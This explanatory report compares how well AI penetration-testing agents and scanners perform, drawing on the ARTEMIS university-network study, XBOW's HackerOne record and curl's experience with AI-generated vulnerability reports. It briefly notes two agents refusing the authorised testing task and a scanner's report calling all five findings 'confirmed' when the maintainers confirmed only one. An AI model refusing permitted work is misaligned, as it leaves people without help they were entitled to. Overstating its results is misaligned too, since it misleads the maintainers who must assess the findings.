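Nobody has a full list of the flaws in a live system, so evaluators can estimate recall only by comparing an agent's findings with the pooled findings of several testers, as in some of the scanner tests. They can measure precision by checking each finding, though the check is usually the owner's decision to accept or reject the report. In the best-documented cases, owners accepted from under 5% to 82% of reports written by or with AI. Much of this range comes from differences in the targets and in the owners' standards.

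### ARTEMIS and ten professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2026), ten professionals, six existing agents and the researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, tested a large university's computer science networks. The networks had about 8,000 hosts, so web applications were only part of the target. Each professional received $2,000 and could work for up to ten hours.

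ARTEMIS divides the work among several agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used only GPT-5, while the other used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each version ran for 16 hours, and the researchers scored the first ten.

Every valid vulnerability earned points for how hard it was to detect and exploit, plus 1 to 8 points for severity. A tester who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it earned none of the exploit points and had a fifth of their value deducted. For example, a critical flaw with 2 points for detection and 8 for exploitation was worth 18 points if the tester exploited it (2 + 8 + 8) and 8.4 if the tester only confirmed it (2 − 1.6 + 8). Invalid submissions didn't change the total score, so, like a success rate, it doesn't measure false alarms.

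| Tester | Rank | Submissions | Valid | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |

The other three agents submitted nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled early. The ten professionals together made 71 submissions, of which 69 (97%) were valid.

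Each agent made so few submissions that one or two can change the percentages a lot. The paper's full list apparently contains only five from Codex, which would raise its share from 57% to 80%.

The mixed version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals, but two professionals found more valid vulnerabilities, 13 each. One of those two ranked fourth because most of the 13 findings were outdated programs with published flaws that the tester had not exploited, though a client might still have preferred that report.

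ARTEMIS checks its own findings but still made several kinds of false alarm. It reported that a default password had worked because the server replied "200 OK", but the server had sent it back to the login page. Three of the GPT-5 version's rejected submissions concerned pages of a data application that anyone could open. The pages evidently existed, but the researchers did not accept them as vulnerabilities. Another submission repeated an earlier finding.

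Together, the professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities. The best of them found 13, a pooled recall of 27%. Adding the mixed version's nine findings to the pool gives it a pooled recall of 16% to 18%, depending on how many of the nine the professionals had also found. Most of the 49 were each found by only one or two people, so more testers would probably have found more flaws, and everyone's true recall was probably lower than these figures.

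ARTEMIS missed one of the easiest serious flaws to find. Eight of the ten professionals found they could control Windows machines through TinyPilot, a device for operating a computer remotely from a browser. ARTEMIS reported two minor faults in TinyPilot's web pages and moved on. Lin and colleagues attribute the miss partly to its trouble with graphical interfaces. Its reliance on the command line helped elsewhere, when both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server whose pages would not load in the professionals' browsers.

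The researchers tested whether ARTEMIS could have found what it missed by giving the GPT-5 version five levels of hint about each of four flaws that humans had found. It found every flaw at least once and succeeded in eight of the 20 trials, but in only one of the eight trials with the vaguest hints. Lin and colleagues conclude that it struggles more to recognise flaws than to exploit them. This is plausible, but they tried each hint only once, and the paper's table and discussion disagree about the TinyPilot flaw. In the table, ARTEMIS found it when told only which host to test and missed it with the fullest hint. In the discussion, it succeeded only with the two fullest hints.

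The paper's abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, with 55% of its submissions valid. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Over the ten scored hours, the cheaper version cost about $30 per valid finding and the other about $66. Neither figure includes the time of the researcher who watched the agent throughout or of the people who checked its submissions.

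The study is only indirect evidence about web testing. Most of the mixed version's valid findings were problems such as open file shares, default passwords and outdated services. None was an SQL injection or XSS flaw, though the professionals found both. The university's staff also knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked.

### XBOW's record on HackerOne

HackerOne is a platform where organisations invite outsiders to report flaws in their systems, often for a reward. XBOW ran its agent on web applications there and published the outcomes of nearly 1,060 submissions in *The Road to Top 1* in June 2025. The agent had no access to the applications' source code, so this record is closer to ordinary web penetration testing.

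| Outcome | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged (mostly acknowledged but not fixed) | 303 |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Salesforce's bounty programme closes a report as "informative" if it has no security impact and as a "duplicate" if someone had already submitted the bug, according to the company's *achieve success with your vulnerability report*. Other programmes may apply the labels differently. XBOW notes that many of its informative reports went to programmes that exclude certain types of flaw, so some of those reports may have described real flaws.

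The programmes had decided 886 of the submissions, and the agent's precision on these depends on how one counts duplicate and informative reports. It is 49% if only resolved and triaged reports count as correct, 64% if duplicates are left out, and 72% if duplicates count as correct. Counting informative reports as correct too raises it to 96%.

The 49% figure is closest to what the programmes gained, because duplicates gave them no new information. A client with no other testers would have wanted most of the duplicates, so 72% may be a better guide in that case. None of the calculations supports XBOW's statement that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real issue.

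These figures also describe the agent and XBOW's staff together. HackerOne's policy on automated tools requires human review, so XBOW's security team checked every finding before submitting it. XBOW does not disclose how many findings the team rejected. If the team had discarded one false alarm for every report it sent, the agent's own precision would have been half the published figure. Reviewers can also lower recall by discarding real flaws.

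XBOW ran automatic checks before the human ones. If the suspected flaw was XSS, for example, a program opened the page in a browser to see whether the script ran. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW advises against trusting a language model's report of a vulnerability and recommends checks that don't use AI. XBOW used such checks for some types of flaw and a language model for others.

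XBOW's agent reached first place on HackerOne's American leaderboard and then, according to *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025), first place worldwide for the second quarter of 2025. The company then stopped pursuing the ranking. A high rank depends mainly on having many accepted reports. XBOW could test thousands of applications at once and chose the most promising targets, so it could outrank a person who tested ten sites and submitted only correct reports. Rank also doesn't measure recall, because missing a flaw doesn't count against a tester.

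### What curl's maintainers received

Curl is a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, and billions of devices contain it. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published an unusually detailed record of the vulnerability reports the project receives. Curl is not a web application, and people usually look for its flaws in the source code. But its maintainers, like a penetration tester's client, must decide which findings are real.

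The curl project's bug bounty began in 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities before it ended. According to Stenberg, more than 15% of submissions used to be real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. Many of the bad reports were "AI slop". One example in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) described a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened. In slides from early 2026, he estimated that slop made up 30% to 70% of submissions, but noted that the exact share was hard to assess.

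ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that curl had received 20 submissions since the start of January 2026, seven of them within 16 hours, and none was a vulnerability, though some were real bugs. Curl ended its rewards on 31 January to remove the incentive for made-up reports.

The reports soon improved. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April the confirmed share was back to 15% or 16%, and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. In an informal poll, developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend. In October, Stenberg described the reports in *ignore the slop* (2026) as typically accurate but too long. Slop had practically disappeared, even though every report of the previous few months had involved AI.

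Better models probably explain part of the improvement, since the reports got better while reporters were using more AI. But curl ended its rewards just before the improvement, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated using its record. Rewards alone do not explain the earlier flood of reports, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid rewards and their report volumes stayed mostly flat.

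Curl's workload stayed above its old level even after the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities returned to 15%. Later in the spring, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. At one report a day, a 15% share means about 55 real vulnerabilities and 310 other reports a year. Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours or days to assess, and that better reports take longer. Several people may also run the same tools and submit the same flaw.

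Reviewing an AI scan's findings can cost far more than running the scan. In his talk, Stenberg quotes the vendor Contrast Security on an AI scan of a large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost about $128,000.

Curl now handles most reports differently. Since 26 October 2026, it has asked people to submit flaws of low or medium severity publicly so that more volunteers can help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg said the maintainers were overloaded and called the change part of a survival strategy.

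### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that looks for flaws in important open-source software, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

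The scanner's precision was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities but 91% for problems of any kind. The fix proposed in the completely wrong report would have introduced the vulnerability the report described. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often labeled bugs as vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs had made up about 43% of the reports curl received earlier in the year.

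The findings came with reproducers, which are programs or instructions that trigger the reported problem. A reproducer can prove that a program misbehaves, but someone still has to decide whether an attacker could gain anything from the misbehavior. Exploit verification would therefore remove invented findings more reliably than harmless ones.

Curl's maintainers had also begun to reject more of the least serious or least likely problems, so they might have confirmed a larger share of the same reports a year earlier. Stricter judging can therefore lower a tool's measured precision on a live system.

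Curl's low rates partly reflect how few serious flaws are easy to find in it. Experts and automated tools have examined its code for decades, but people can combine its many options in an almost endless number of odd ways, most of them harmless. A careful tool could judge nearly all of these correctly and still raise more false alarms than there are real vulnerabilities to find, as in the earlier example with 10 real flaws and 1,000 harmless places. The university network had many weak machines, so a suspicious sign there was much more likely to be a real flaw. The 82% for ARTEMIS and the 11% for OSS-Scanner therefore do not show which tool is more careful. A tool's precision can also fall as an owner fixes the flaws it finds, because the harmless oddities remain.

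### Flaws that remain after an empty report

Several AI tools examined curl during 2026, and the maintainers confirmed only a minority of what each reported.

| Month | Source | Reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Mythos, first scan | 5 | 1 |
| June | Engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI | 22 | 1 at the time |
| August | AISLE | 29 | 6 within days |
| November | OSS-Scanner | 45 | 5 |

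In a passage quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg found it amusing that the Mythos report had called all five of its findings "confirmed". The June list, which he mentions in his weekly email of 12 June 2026, covered issues of varying severity, so its low share does not mean the other 21 were false alarms.

On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE, a company that sells AI code audits, then sent its 29 reports. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, presents the result as six CVEs to zero. All six flaws were of low severity. The count also excludes anything the other tools had found earlier, because curl's developers had already dealt with it. The result is good evidence that AISLE's tool found flaws the others had missed, but not that its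 overall recall was higher.

Recall estimated from the flaws known on 24 August would have been too high for every earlier tool. Discoveries continued after AISLE's reports. Anthropic's scanner found a high-severity flaw that curl fixed in an October release. Stenberg's weekly email of 16 October 2026 links that release to 24 published vulnerabilities. By 5 December, according to his weekly email, curl had another 19 vulnerabilities waiting for publication, and OSS-Scanner had sent 25 new findings that nobody had yet assessed.
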